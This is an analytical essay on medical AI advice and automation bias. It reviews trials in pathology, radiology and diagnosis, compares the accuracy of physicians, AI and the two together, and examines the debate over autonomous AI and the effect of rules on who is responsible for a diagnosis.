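In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when they saw predictions from a biased AI. An accompanying editorial led by Rohan Khera of Yale warned that the time pressure many clinicians face would probably make such errors worse, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this estimate before they test a tumour's DNA, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a falsely negative result. The participants judged 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown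 for half of the images.

The researchers trained a real model on one collection of breast cancer images and then used it on images from other collections as well. It was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest. Using the model's own errors, instead of planting them, is closer to what happens when a hospital buys software developed on other hospitals' patients.

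The AI improved the estimates on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the AI's influence did slightly more harm than good when participants judged whether a sample had at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgments, participants switched to the AI's side of this threshold, which corrected 29 judgments and made 38 wrong.

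Both results can hold because a more accurate estimate can still fall on the wrong side of the cutoff for testing. Suppose 26% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, a pathologist first estimates 34%, and the AI proposes 14%. If she settles halfway, at 24%, her error shrinks from 8 points to 2, but she now wrongly concludes that the sample has too few tumour cells to test. Whether advice helps therefore depends partly on how the physician has to use the estimate.

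Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful switches by all 560 assisted judgments to get an automation bias rate of about 7%, which fits the 6% to 11% that an older review found in other specialties. The over-reliance rate, the share of wrong recommendations that people followed, must be higher, because the 560 include judgments in which the AI was right or the participant had been wrong to begin with. But some of the 38 switches may have nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists vary widely on this task, and one who estimates 27% today might say 23% in two weeks without any advice. A second round without AI for some of the participants would have shown how often that happens.

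The countdown did not increase the number of harmful switches, which was 19 both with and without it. The average error in those switches was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that people rely on the AI more when they are rushed. On average, participants moved 48% of the way from their own first estimate to the AI's when they had time, and 54% under a countdown. Whether that shift improves the final estimate depends on whether the AI is right. The editorial's warning was therefore partly correct, at least for a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues point out that the pressure on real pathologists comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a time limit on each image, and may affect them differently.

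### Experience and confidence

In the same study, more experienced participants moved less towards the AI's estimate. The difference between those with under five years of experience and those with over fifteen was about 18 percentage points, though only two participants had under five years.

Dratsch and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2023, with much larger effects. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

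The most experienced radiologists caught many more of the wrong suggestions than the other groups did, and they did just as well when the suggestion was right. Experience therefore seems to have made them more discerning, not just more resistant to the AI. Wrong suggestions still led them to the wrong rating more than half the time, so a hospital that relies on senior staff to catch an AI's errors will miss many of them.

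In other tasks, experience has made physicians worse at using good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested examiners' judgments about Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI, and more often changed their minds in the wrong direction. They also stayed more confident than the others whether or not the AI was right. If the study had given only wrong advice, their reluctance would have looked like good independent judgment. Studies can detect under-reliance only if some of the advice is right. Under-reliance also occurs in working clinics.

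Physicians can have years of experience and still know little about a particular task. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the physicians had practised for an average of 13 years in the first and 11 in the second, but none had ever seen Lyndsay syndrome. A radiologist who has read 50,000 mammograms can use that experience to judge a wrong suggestion about the next one, but she may be no better able than a junior doctor to judge an LLM's answer about a rare skin disease.

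Rosbach and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in each judgment. People who had been more confident when working alone moved slightly less towards the AI's estimate, although this result was of borderline statistical significance. People who were more confident while using the AI had moved further towards its estimate. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured may make people rely on the AI more, but relying on the AI could equally make people more confident, since someone who adopts its estimate has a second opinion that agrees with hers. Average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 when the AI was present. Accuracy rose too, so part of the extra confidence was justified, but physicians can't rely on low confidence to warn them of errors if their confidence also rises when they move towards a wrong answer.

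### How often real tools err

Experiments with planted errors measure what happens when advice is wrong, but not how often a tool in a hospital errs, because the researchers set the error rate. Qazi and colleagues put errors into half the recommendations for one group, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong.

Without the error rate, it isn't possible to say whether a tool does more harm than good. If *q* is the share of wrong recommendations, *g* the gain in accuracy from a right one and *l* the loss from a wrong one, both compared with no advice, then

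net effect = (1 − *q*)*g* − *ql*

Suppose right advice raises physicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 25. A tool that is wrong in 5% of cases then raises accuracy by 3.5 points overall, while one that is wrong in 30% lowers it by 4. The break-even error rate is *g*/(*g* + *l*), where *g* is the gain from right advice and *l* is the loss from wrong advice, or about 17% in this example. A tool can therefore help patients overall even if its wrong advice causes a large loss. Two hospitals could observe the same loss per error and rightly make opposite decisions about buying a tool, if its error rate differs between them.

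Qazi and colleagues' results can't go directly into this formula because their trial had no group without AI. The 28-point loss on flawed cases is relative to sound advice, so it equals *g* + *l*, and the trial does not show how much of it is *g* and how much is *l*.

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that if an AI rarely errs, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors it makes. A physician who sees three bad recommendations in six cases may well become suspicious, while one who has seen 200 good ones in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. The experiments could therefore underestimate how often physicians follow a wrong recommendation from a good tool. Testing this would require each physician to review hundreds of cases, which few would agree to do unpaid.

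Real errors probably also occur in different cases from planted ones. Researchers can plant an error in any case, including one that most physicians would get right, and in Qazi and colleagues' trial the group given sound advice made the right diagnosis about 90% of the time. A real tool is more likely to fail on difficult cases, such as a rare tumour or a blurred scan. The physician is then less able to notice the error, but the error also makes less difference, since she might have been wrong without it. Which effect matters more will vary between tools. A tool may also fail systematically for some patients, as Jabbour and colleagues' biased AI did. AuntMinnieEurope quotes the editorial's point that physicians' deference to such a tool may benefit the patients for whom it works well and harm the others. An average over all patients would not show this difference.

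Fixed written cases also can't show whether wrong advice changes what a physician asks the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of LLM advice on diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, while a newer kind of tool makes suggestions during the consultation, when the physician is still asking questions. A physician who has just read the suggestion "gallstones" may never ask about chest pain, which a written case would include whatever the AI suggested.

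## Experiments comparing physician, AI and the two together

A hospital that buys an AI to read head scans has to decide whether a radiologist should check its readings. The radiologist will catch some of the AI's errors but will also overrule some of its correct readings. To find out which happens more often, researchers compare how physicians alone, the AI alone, and physicians using the AI perform on the same cases.

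Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of cases with right advice that the physician gets right, and *s* the share of cases with wrong advice that she gets right. Then

accuracy of the pair = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

and the pair beats the AI alone only if

(1 − *a*) × *s* > *a* × (1 − *r*)

In other words, the AI errors she corrects must outnumber the right answers she spoils. Physician A, in the earlier example of 100 cases, followed 95% of the right recommendations and rejected 40% of the wrong ones, so *r* is 0.95 and *s* is 0.40. If she keeps these habits while the AI improves, the results per 100 cases are:

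| AI alone | AI errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 84% |
| 90% | 4 of 10 | 4.5 of 90 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 0.4 of 1 | 4.95 of 99 | 94.45% |

The physician improves on an AI that is right in 80% of cases but lowers the accuracy of one that is right in 90%, even though she does nothing differently. The better AI makes half as many errors for her to correct and gives more right answers that she might wrongly override. If she corrects a share *s* of the AI's errors and keeps a share *r* of its right answers, she stops adding accuracy once the AI's own accuracy reaches *s*/(*s* + 1 − *r*), which is about 89% here.

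A physician who accepts every AI recommendation is exactly as accurate as the AI, so over-reliance can't make the two together less accurate than the AI alone. They do worse than the AI only when the physician rejects too much correct advice. Telling physicians to be more sceptical of a very accurate tool could therefore lower their accuracy.

The formula treats *r* and *s* as fixed, but a physician would probably overrule a better AI less often, which would change them. It also counts all errors equally. Suppose an AI clears 600 head scans as normal but misses a bleed in three of them. A radiologist who checks all 600 finds two of the bleeds and raises 12 false alarms. Her review increases the number of errors from 3 to 13, but most people would accept 12 unnecessary follow-up scans to find two bleeds.

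A pair can also score below the AI and still do much better than the physician would alone. If physician A is right in 75% of cases without advice, she has good reason to use an AI that is right in 90%, even if the hospital would gain half a percentage point in accuracy by using the AI alone.

### GPT-4 with and without a physician

At the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 and their usual references, and half had only the references. Graders scored the answers much as in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

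GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval of 2 to 30 points, partly because GPT-4 answered each case only three times.

The trial doesn't establish whether physicians saw the right answers and rejected them. They had access to GPT-4, but a physician who typed in a short question may never have seen anything like the answer that scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists poor prompting, anchoring on a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions as possible explanations, and notes that the trial tested none of them. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Software that automatically sends the whole case to the LLM would solve a prompting problem, but it wouldn't help a physician who ignores the reply.

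Physicians did benefit from AI support when deciding what to do next. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 92 physicians five cases that had no single right answer. One kind of question concerned a 2-centimetre lump found by chance on a scan of a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeat scans may be better for one with little time left to live.

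Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. A perfect score required every answer that a panel of experts considered reasonable, so these low figures don't mean bad care. Graders took no points off for wrong answers, so a response that listed eight steps, two of them harmful, could beat one that listed four good ones. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians with GPT-4 may have scored better simply by writing more. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it.

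*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the two trials differed in their tasks, information and scoring, any of which could explain the contrast in their results. The results therefore don't show that LLMs help physicians more with choosing treatments than with diagnosis.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) provides more direct evidence of unused advice. It includes a randomized study of physicians using GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model. Physicians scored modestly higher with its help, but still below the best LLMs alone. Those who used it had fewer than two exchanges with it on average. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans.

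But the physicians' own plans also contained good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had missed. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own answers or GPT-5.4's. The physicians didn't combine the two sets of recommendations well.

### Who gives the first opinion

Everett and colleagues tested physicians working with an adapted version of GPT-4, using the cases and scoring from Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial. They recruited 70 US physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the physician-first group, 43 physicians answered with their usual references, pasted the case and their answers into the model, and then kept or revised those answers. Their initial answers also served as the baseline for physicians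 working without AI.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's summary gives 90% for the AI alone, probably because it uses the median.) Physicians scored higher with the AI in either order, but neither group outscored the AI alone.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the collaborative design, since the model on its own did about as well in both. But nobody randomly assigned physicians to one trial or the other. About a third of the participants in the earlier trial were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in the later one, so practice may account for some of the gain. The physician-first group also got a second look at each case, which alone might have produced some of its 7-point improvement. A group that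 reconsidered its answers without advice would have tested this.

When physicians went first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. That ratio is encouraging for a physician deciding whether to consult the AI, but a hospital can't tell from it whether the physicians improved on the AI's own answers.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the physician-first group on the final diagnosis and next steps. The overall difference was 3 points, which could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10. Even if the advantage is real, it may depend on the AI being more accurate than the physicians. Physicians who see the AI's answer first may be more likely to adopt it, which helps when the AI scores 87% and physicians alone score 75%, but would hurt if the AI scored 60%.

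Another explanation is that the AI anchored on the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of physician-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. The model had the physician's answers in its input, with instructions to disregard them when it analysed the case. If so, its agreement is weak evidence that she is right, as with the leading questions that one of the German trainees described. Developers could prevent this by giving the model her answers only after it has analysed the case.

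Timing may also affect how closely physicians follow an AI. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called PULSE on 82 published cases of rare hormonal diseases. PULSE uses an LLM to generate several lists of possible diagnoses, picks the most consistent candidates, searches the medical literature for each and revises its answer. Its top diagnosis was right in 57% of cases. Junior specialists averaged 35% without help, while the one senior specialist reached 66%.

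Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then reviewed PULSE's answer. All five improved, to between 48% and 56% correct, but none reached PULSE's 57%. After seeing PULSE's answer, they corrected 35% to 47% of their initial wrong diagnoses. Six other physicians, three of them residents, had PULSE's output available while they worked and scored between 45% and 62%. The best of them got only four more cases right than PULSE, a difference that chance could easily explain.

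In this experiment, physicians who diagnosed alone before using PULSE ended up agreeing with it more closely than those who used it throughout, although the two-step workflow is supposed to protect a physician's own view. Their correctness correlated with PULSE's at 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for those who used PULSE throughout. Perhaps physicians who have finished their own analysis treat a contrary answer as a correction, while those still working treat it as one more piece of information. But the two groups were made up of different people, with only five or six in each, so personal habits could account for the difference.

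Independence from the AI also had both benefits and drawbacks. Among the physicians who used PULSE throughout, the share of cases in which the physician was right and PULSE was wrong ranged from 4% to 17%, while the share in which PULSE was right and the physician was wrong ranged from 7% to 24%. These shares are the two sides of the inequality above, and the second is likely to be larger for most physicians who depart from a better adviser.

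Liu and colleagues (2025) found more benefit when clinicians reviewed the case and the AI's output at the same time. Their analysis covered 52 clinical studies, according to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. The finding fits better with Everett and colleagues' result than with the usual advice to commit to a reading before seeing the AI's output. Hospitals could still prefer that two-step workflow for other reasons, such as keeping trainees in practice or recording the physician's initial judgment.

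### Radiologists and mammograms

Everett and colleagues mention earlier radiology experiments in which readers anchored on an AI's assessment when they saw it first. Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment reports enough figures to compare a reader and AI together with the AI alone. The AI was right in 28 of the 40 later suggestions, an accuracy of 70%. The table applies the formula to this accuracy and to a hypothetical AI that is right 90% of the time.

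| Radiologists | Right after right advice (*r*) | Right after wrong advice (*s*) | Pair, AI 70% right | Pair, AI 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% | 74% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% | 75% |
| Most experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% | 78% |

Only the most experienced radiologists would beat an AI that is right 70% of the time, by about one percentage point. All three groups would do much worse than an AI that is right 90% of the time. The inexperienced group would fall short of the 70% AI because it gave the wrong rating in a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. The radiologists thus gave too much weight to wrong suggestions and too little to right ones.

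These figures probably make radiologists look worse than they are in practice. Radiologists rate mammograms on a scale of suspicion, and some of the ratings that counted as wrong may have been only one step off.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a bleed on a scan, and an AI tool then reports one. The tool is right 90% of the time, both when there is a bleed and when there isn't. If its errors are independent of hers, proper weighting raises the odds of a bleed from 1:4 to 9:4, or a probability of about 69%. If she raises her estimate only to 40% and writes "no bleed", she has taken the advice into account but given it too little weight. Few people can do this calculation in their heads, and the errors are often not independent, since a faint bleed is hard for both the radiologist and the tool to detect.

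A hospital could avoid the problem by giving the AI and the radiologist separate roles, as Rajpurkar and Topol propose, but only if local tests can identify in advance the scans on which the AI almost never errs. The radiologist would also lose the chance to find the two bleeds among the 600 cleared scans.

### Averages across many experiments

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, mostly outside medicine, that compared people, an AI and the two together. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the pair would score about 6 points above people alone and 2 points below whichever was better alone.

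According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), pairing people with AI improved results when the people outperformed the AI and worsened them when the AI outperformed the people. The formula predicts this for people whose habits don't change much.

Two meta-analyses from 2026, by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, looked specifically at clinicians who used LLMs. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that clinicians with LLM assistance did better on average than those without it on several measures of diagnosis. But the size of the effect varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. The reviews also found substantial risks of bias, including publication bias. If researchers are less likely to publish trials in which the LLM made no difference, the published average will be too high.

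An average effect is of limited use when the studies differ this much. If one trial finds a gain of 12 points and another a loss of 4, the average gain is 4 points, but a hospital should not expect that gain from its own tool. It needs to know which trial's physicians, cases and software resemble its own. Comparing clinicians who use an LLM with unassisted clinicians also does not show whether the LLM would have done better alone.

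Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of teams of clinicians and AI. Most studies reported benefits, especially those on reading images and other diagnostic material. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

### The argument for leaving the physician out

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that AI alone will probably give better care than physicians with AI. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* limits the claim to "cognitive" tasks: gathering information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic diseases. The argument runs as follows:

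1. AI already matches or outperforms physicians at these tasks.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
3. The gap will widen, because AI is improving while physicians who rely on it lose skills.
4. Therefore AI alone will probably provide the best care at these tasks.

According to epocrates, the viewpoint predicts that such systems will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, and says its conclusion is "unsettling but seems probable".

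Two of the four authors have business interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. That is a reason to check their evidence closely, but their opponents have interests too. The AMA represents physicians, and its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

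Much of the evidence for the claim that AI already outperforms physicians comes from difficult or simulated cases. In one study the viewpoint cites, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 hard cases. The physicians in the Microsoft study couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which they would normally do with a difficult case, so the comparison is a better measure of the system's knowledge than of how much it would improve care.

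The wider evidence has the same weakness. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, in which nearly half the studies used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. The viewpoint acknowledges that few studies took place in real clinics. Topol replied that the viewpoint's claim "remains unproven".

The claim that people reduce the accuracy of a better AI has more support. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports results on 40 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an LLM from Anthropic, and two groups of physicians. A case counted as correct for a group if more than half of its members got it right. The LLM was right in 36 cases. Senior physicians were right in 23 without its help and 33 with it, and less senior physicians in 16 and 27. Both groups did much better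 with the LLM's help, but neither matched the LLM alone.

The senior physicians' results fit the formula. With help, they were right in 32 of the 36 cases where the LLM was right and in one of the four where it was wrong, so

(36/40) × (32/36) + (4/40) × (1/4) = 82.5%

compared with 90% for the LLM. Before they saw its advice, there was no case in which the senior group was right and the LLM wrong, so they had little to add.

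*Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) reports a more extreme example from Emanuel, who argues that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, physicians who correct it are more likely to introduce errors than to find them. The arithmetic supports him. A physician who catches 40% of such an AI's errors improves accuracy only if she wrongly overrules fewer than about one in 2,500 of its correct recommendations. She couldn't do that if she judged every case afresh, but she might if she intervened only when she had specific information that the AI lacked, such as a symptom the patient had just mentioned.

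But no current study shows an AI that is right 99.9% of the time across ordinary medical practice, and people may still be able to improve on the answers of a less accurate one. *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx*, from UCSF CODEX, a university centre that works on diagnosis, describes a study in which the combined diagnoses of a clinician and one LLM were more accurate than either alone. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports on a study by Lam and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025), in which physicians' input improved AI models' performance on complex cases. Together with the unused recommendations in *First, do NOHARM*, these studies suggest that physicians and LLMs still make different mistakes. If so, a better way of combining their answers could be more accurate than the AI alone, even when the AI is the better diagnostician.

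So far, adding a person to a better-performing AI has usually made the results worse, but the outcome depends on *r* and *s*, which hospitals can try to raise. Chess suggests that any benefit from doing so may not last. Medical Economics describes how computers overtook unaided human players around the turn of the century and, by 2017, had also surpassed the best teams of people and computers. However, chess players and computers see the same board, whereas a physician can notice that a patient winces or smells of alcohol, information that may never reach the software. How long physicians keep that advantage depends on what future systems can see and ask.

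The viewpoint predicts that the gap will widen, partly because physicians will lose skill at tasks they hand over and practice less. In the formula, this would mostly lower *s*, since a physician who has stopped reading scans alone will catch fewer wrong readings. She could then fall behind the AI even if it stopped improving.

### Emergency patients in Boston

Some of the best evidence that AI can outperform physicians at diagnosis comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026). The researchers tested OpenAI's o1 models, from 2024, in six experiments. Five used written cases or teaching exercises, and the sixth used the unedited records of 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department.

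The model and two attending physicians in internal medicine each listed up to five diagnoses for these patients at three points. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which lists came from the AI. The table shows the share of patients for whom the list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

| Information available at | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
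| Arrival (triage) | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Examination by the emergency physician | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The gap was widest at arrival, when the least information was available. At that point, o1 succeeded with nine more of the 76 patients than Physician 1 did, compared with only two more at admission.

This supports the viewpoint's first premise better than exam questions do. However, two internists don't represent all physicians, let alone specialists in emergency medicine, and they had only the text of the record, without seeing the patient. Listing the right diagnosis is also not the same as making a decision, and Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency staff mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. In a separate experiment with teaching cases, o1-preview was not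 significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss.

In the same study, o1-preview had a median score of 89% on the five cases from Goh and colleagues' management trial, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone and 41% for physicians with GPT-4. Graders still took no points off for wrong answers, and five cases is a small sample. But a gap this large suggests that results for physicians with a 2023 model are a poor guide to how physicians would compare with a current one.

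The experiments by Brodeur and colleagues can't test whether a physician worsens the performance of an AI that outperforms them, because no physician in the experiments worked with o1. The researchers say their results reflect "only model performance" and call the emergency experiment a proof of concept. They ask for studies of how people and AI work together and for trials with patients, and don't infer that the model is ready to practise alone. An earlier version from December 2024 was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the title in *Science* doesn't include "superhuman".

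Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, also worked on the trials by Goh and by Everett. The results are compatible with his and Parsons's argument about treatment decisions, but they make it harder to argue that having a physician check the diagnosis itself improves accuracy.

A direct test of the viewpoint would randomly assign patients to an AI alone or to a physician who uses the same AI. Emanuel agrees that such studies are needed, and told Southwick that the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment tends to hold them back.

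## Experiments that change the responsibility rule or the display

Hospitals can try to help physicians reject more of an AI adviser's wrong recommendations, and override fewer of its correct ones, by changing what they tell physicians about responsibility or what they display beside the advice. In the experiments so far, messages that prompt physicians to check a particular recommendation have helped more than general statements about who is responsible.

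### Three responsibility rules

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned 105 physicians in China to four groups. They excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult:

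1. Before the cases, the physician read her group's statement about responsibility, if it had one.
2. For each case, she gave a first diagnosis and rated her confidence in it from 1 to 7.
3. She then saw a diagnosis and supporting reasons from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model.
4. If the two diagnoses matched, she went on to the next case. If they differed, the program asked whether she wanted to change hers, and she rated her confidence again.

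One group read that the physician alone was responsible for the final diagnosis, and another read that she bore half the responsibility. In a third group, whenever the physician and the AI disagreed, the program reminded her to check the information and take responsibility for her decision. Liu and Wu call this "dynamic responsibility". The control group read nothing about responsibility.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control | P value | Confidence gap |
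|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points | .93 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points | .07 | 0.383 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 points | .004 | 0.040 |

(The P value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the rule had no effect.)

Telling physicians that they alone were responsible changed almost nothing. This may be because they already believed it, as most of the physicians in the interviews did. In that case, the control group was working under the same assumption without being told.

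The equal group did worse than the control group, but chance could explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 19.9 points to a gain of 0.7. It is also unclear who these physicians thought they were sharing responsibility with. Liu and Wu's article describes a division between clinicians and the developers of the algorithm. The trial's protocol, also titled *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, describes a division between the clinician and the AI system, which, unlike the developers, could not be held accountable for its half.

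The equal and reminder groups endorsed the AI's reasoning and changed their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than the other two groups. Yet the reminder group's final accuracy was 22 percentage points higher than the equal group's. If the two groups started out equally accurate, they must have changed different answers. Suppose physicians in both groups began with six of the ten cases right and changed two answers, on average. The reminder group would have to change 1.6 answers from wrong to right and 0.4 from right to wrong to finish with 7.2 right, while the equal group would have to change 0.5 from wrong to right and 1.5 from right to wrong to finish with 5.0.

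Adopting the AI's answer can turn a physician's right answer into a wrong one only if the AI is wrong. If physicians lost right answers this way, GPT-5.2 must have made quite a few mistakes, which would be surprising for such a recent model on licensing-exam cases. Liu and Wu do not report how often it was right. If it was right in nine of the ten cases, physicians in every group would have done better by copying it. Some of the 22-point difference may also have existed before anyone saw the advice. The groups' first diagnoses did not differ significantly in accuracy, but with 24 physicians in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of several points.

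### What the reminder proves

The reminder and the full-responsibility statement both made the physician responsible for the final decision, so the 12-point difference between those groups is weak evidence about how to divide responsibility. The reminder appeared when there was something to check and included an instruction to check it. According to the protocol, the reminder group also saw how confident the AI was, though the article doesn't mention this. Any of these differences could have raised accuracy.

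A fifth group could have seen the message "please check the findings again" at each disagreement, with no mention of responsibility. If that group had also reached about 72%, hospitals could use the reminder without changing the responsibility rule.

Liu and Wu suggest that physicians in the equal group may have felt less responsible and left some of the thinking to the AI. They acknowledge that this is only a plausible explanation, because they never asked physicians how responsible they felt. The physicians also knew which rule they were under, and a message telling them to check again may have revealed what the researchers hoped to see.

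The trial's registry record, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the whole session as about 10 minutes, including the final questionnaire, so the physicians had less than a minute per case. A message that makes a hurried physician pause may help her more than it would help one who has already spent ten minutes on the patient.

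Liu and Wu registered the trial in June 2026, almost five months after it ended. They say they filed their plan on another platform before collecting data and kept to it, though in the protocol they say only that they filed it before formal analysis. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias low but warned readers that late registration does not stop researchers from changing their outcome measures after seeing the results.

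The equal group sizes are also odd. The article describes simple randomization, in which a computer assigns each physician independently. The chance that this would split 96 physicians into four groups of exactly 24 is about one in a thousand. The platform may have filled each group up to a quota, which would be harmless, but the article doesn't mention one.

Even if the reminder works, it can't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because the program then moves straight on to the next case. Liu and Wu also expect that physicians who see the reminder often may start to ignore it.

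### The confidence gap

The reminder group's confidence gap of 0.04 looks too good to be true. Liu and Wu define the gap as the absolute difference between confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and correctness, which is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. If *p* is the share of right diagnoses, *c* the average confidence in those and *d* the average confidence in the wrong ones, then a gap computed case by case averages

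*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

Here *p* is 0.717. Even if physicians gave every right diagnosis the top rating, so that *c* is 1, the gap would be 0.283*d*. This equals 0.04 only if *d* is about 0.14, which is less than 2 on the 7-point scale. The physicians would have had to be certain of all their right diagnoses and have almost no confidence in their wrong ones, in which case they would have known which answers to change.

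The figure makes sense if Liu and Wu compared each physician's average confidence with her share of right answers. A physician with seven right diagnoses out of ten and an average confidence of 0.74 has a gap of 0.04 on this measure. If she was equally confident in all ten, her average gap per case would be 0.40. The small gap shows that she knew roughly how often she was right, but she may not have known which diagnoses were wrong.

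The gaps may have been averaged with their plus and minus signs, so that overconfident and underconfident physicians cancelled out. The standard deviation in the reminder group is 0.084, more than twice the average gap, which is unusual for a quantity that can't fall below zero. If the signs were kept, adding each group's average gap to its accuracy gives its average confidence, which is 74% in the control group, 76% in the reminder group and 88% in the equal group. The reminder group would then be better calibrated than the control group almost entirely because it was right more often. The equal group's result would be more worrying, because its physicians would have been more confident than the control group while getting fewer cases right.

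### Accountability among pilots and students

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people held accountable for accuracy checked automation more. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students, who identified targets in simulated combat using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

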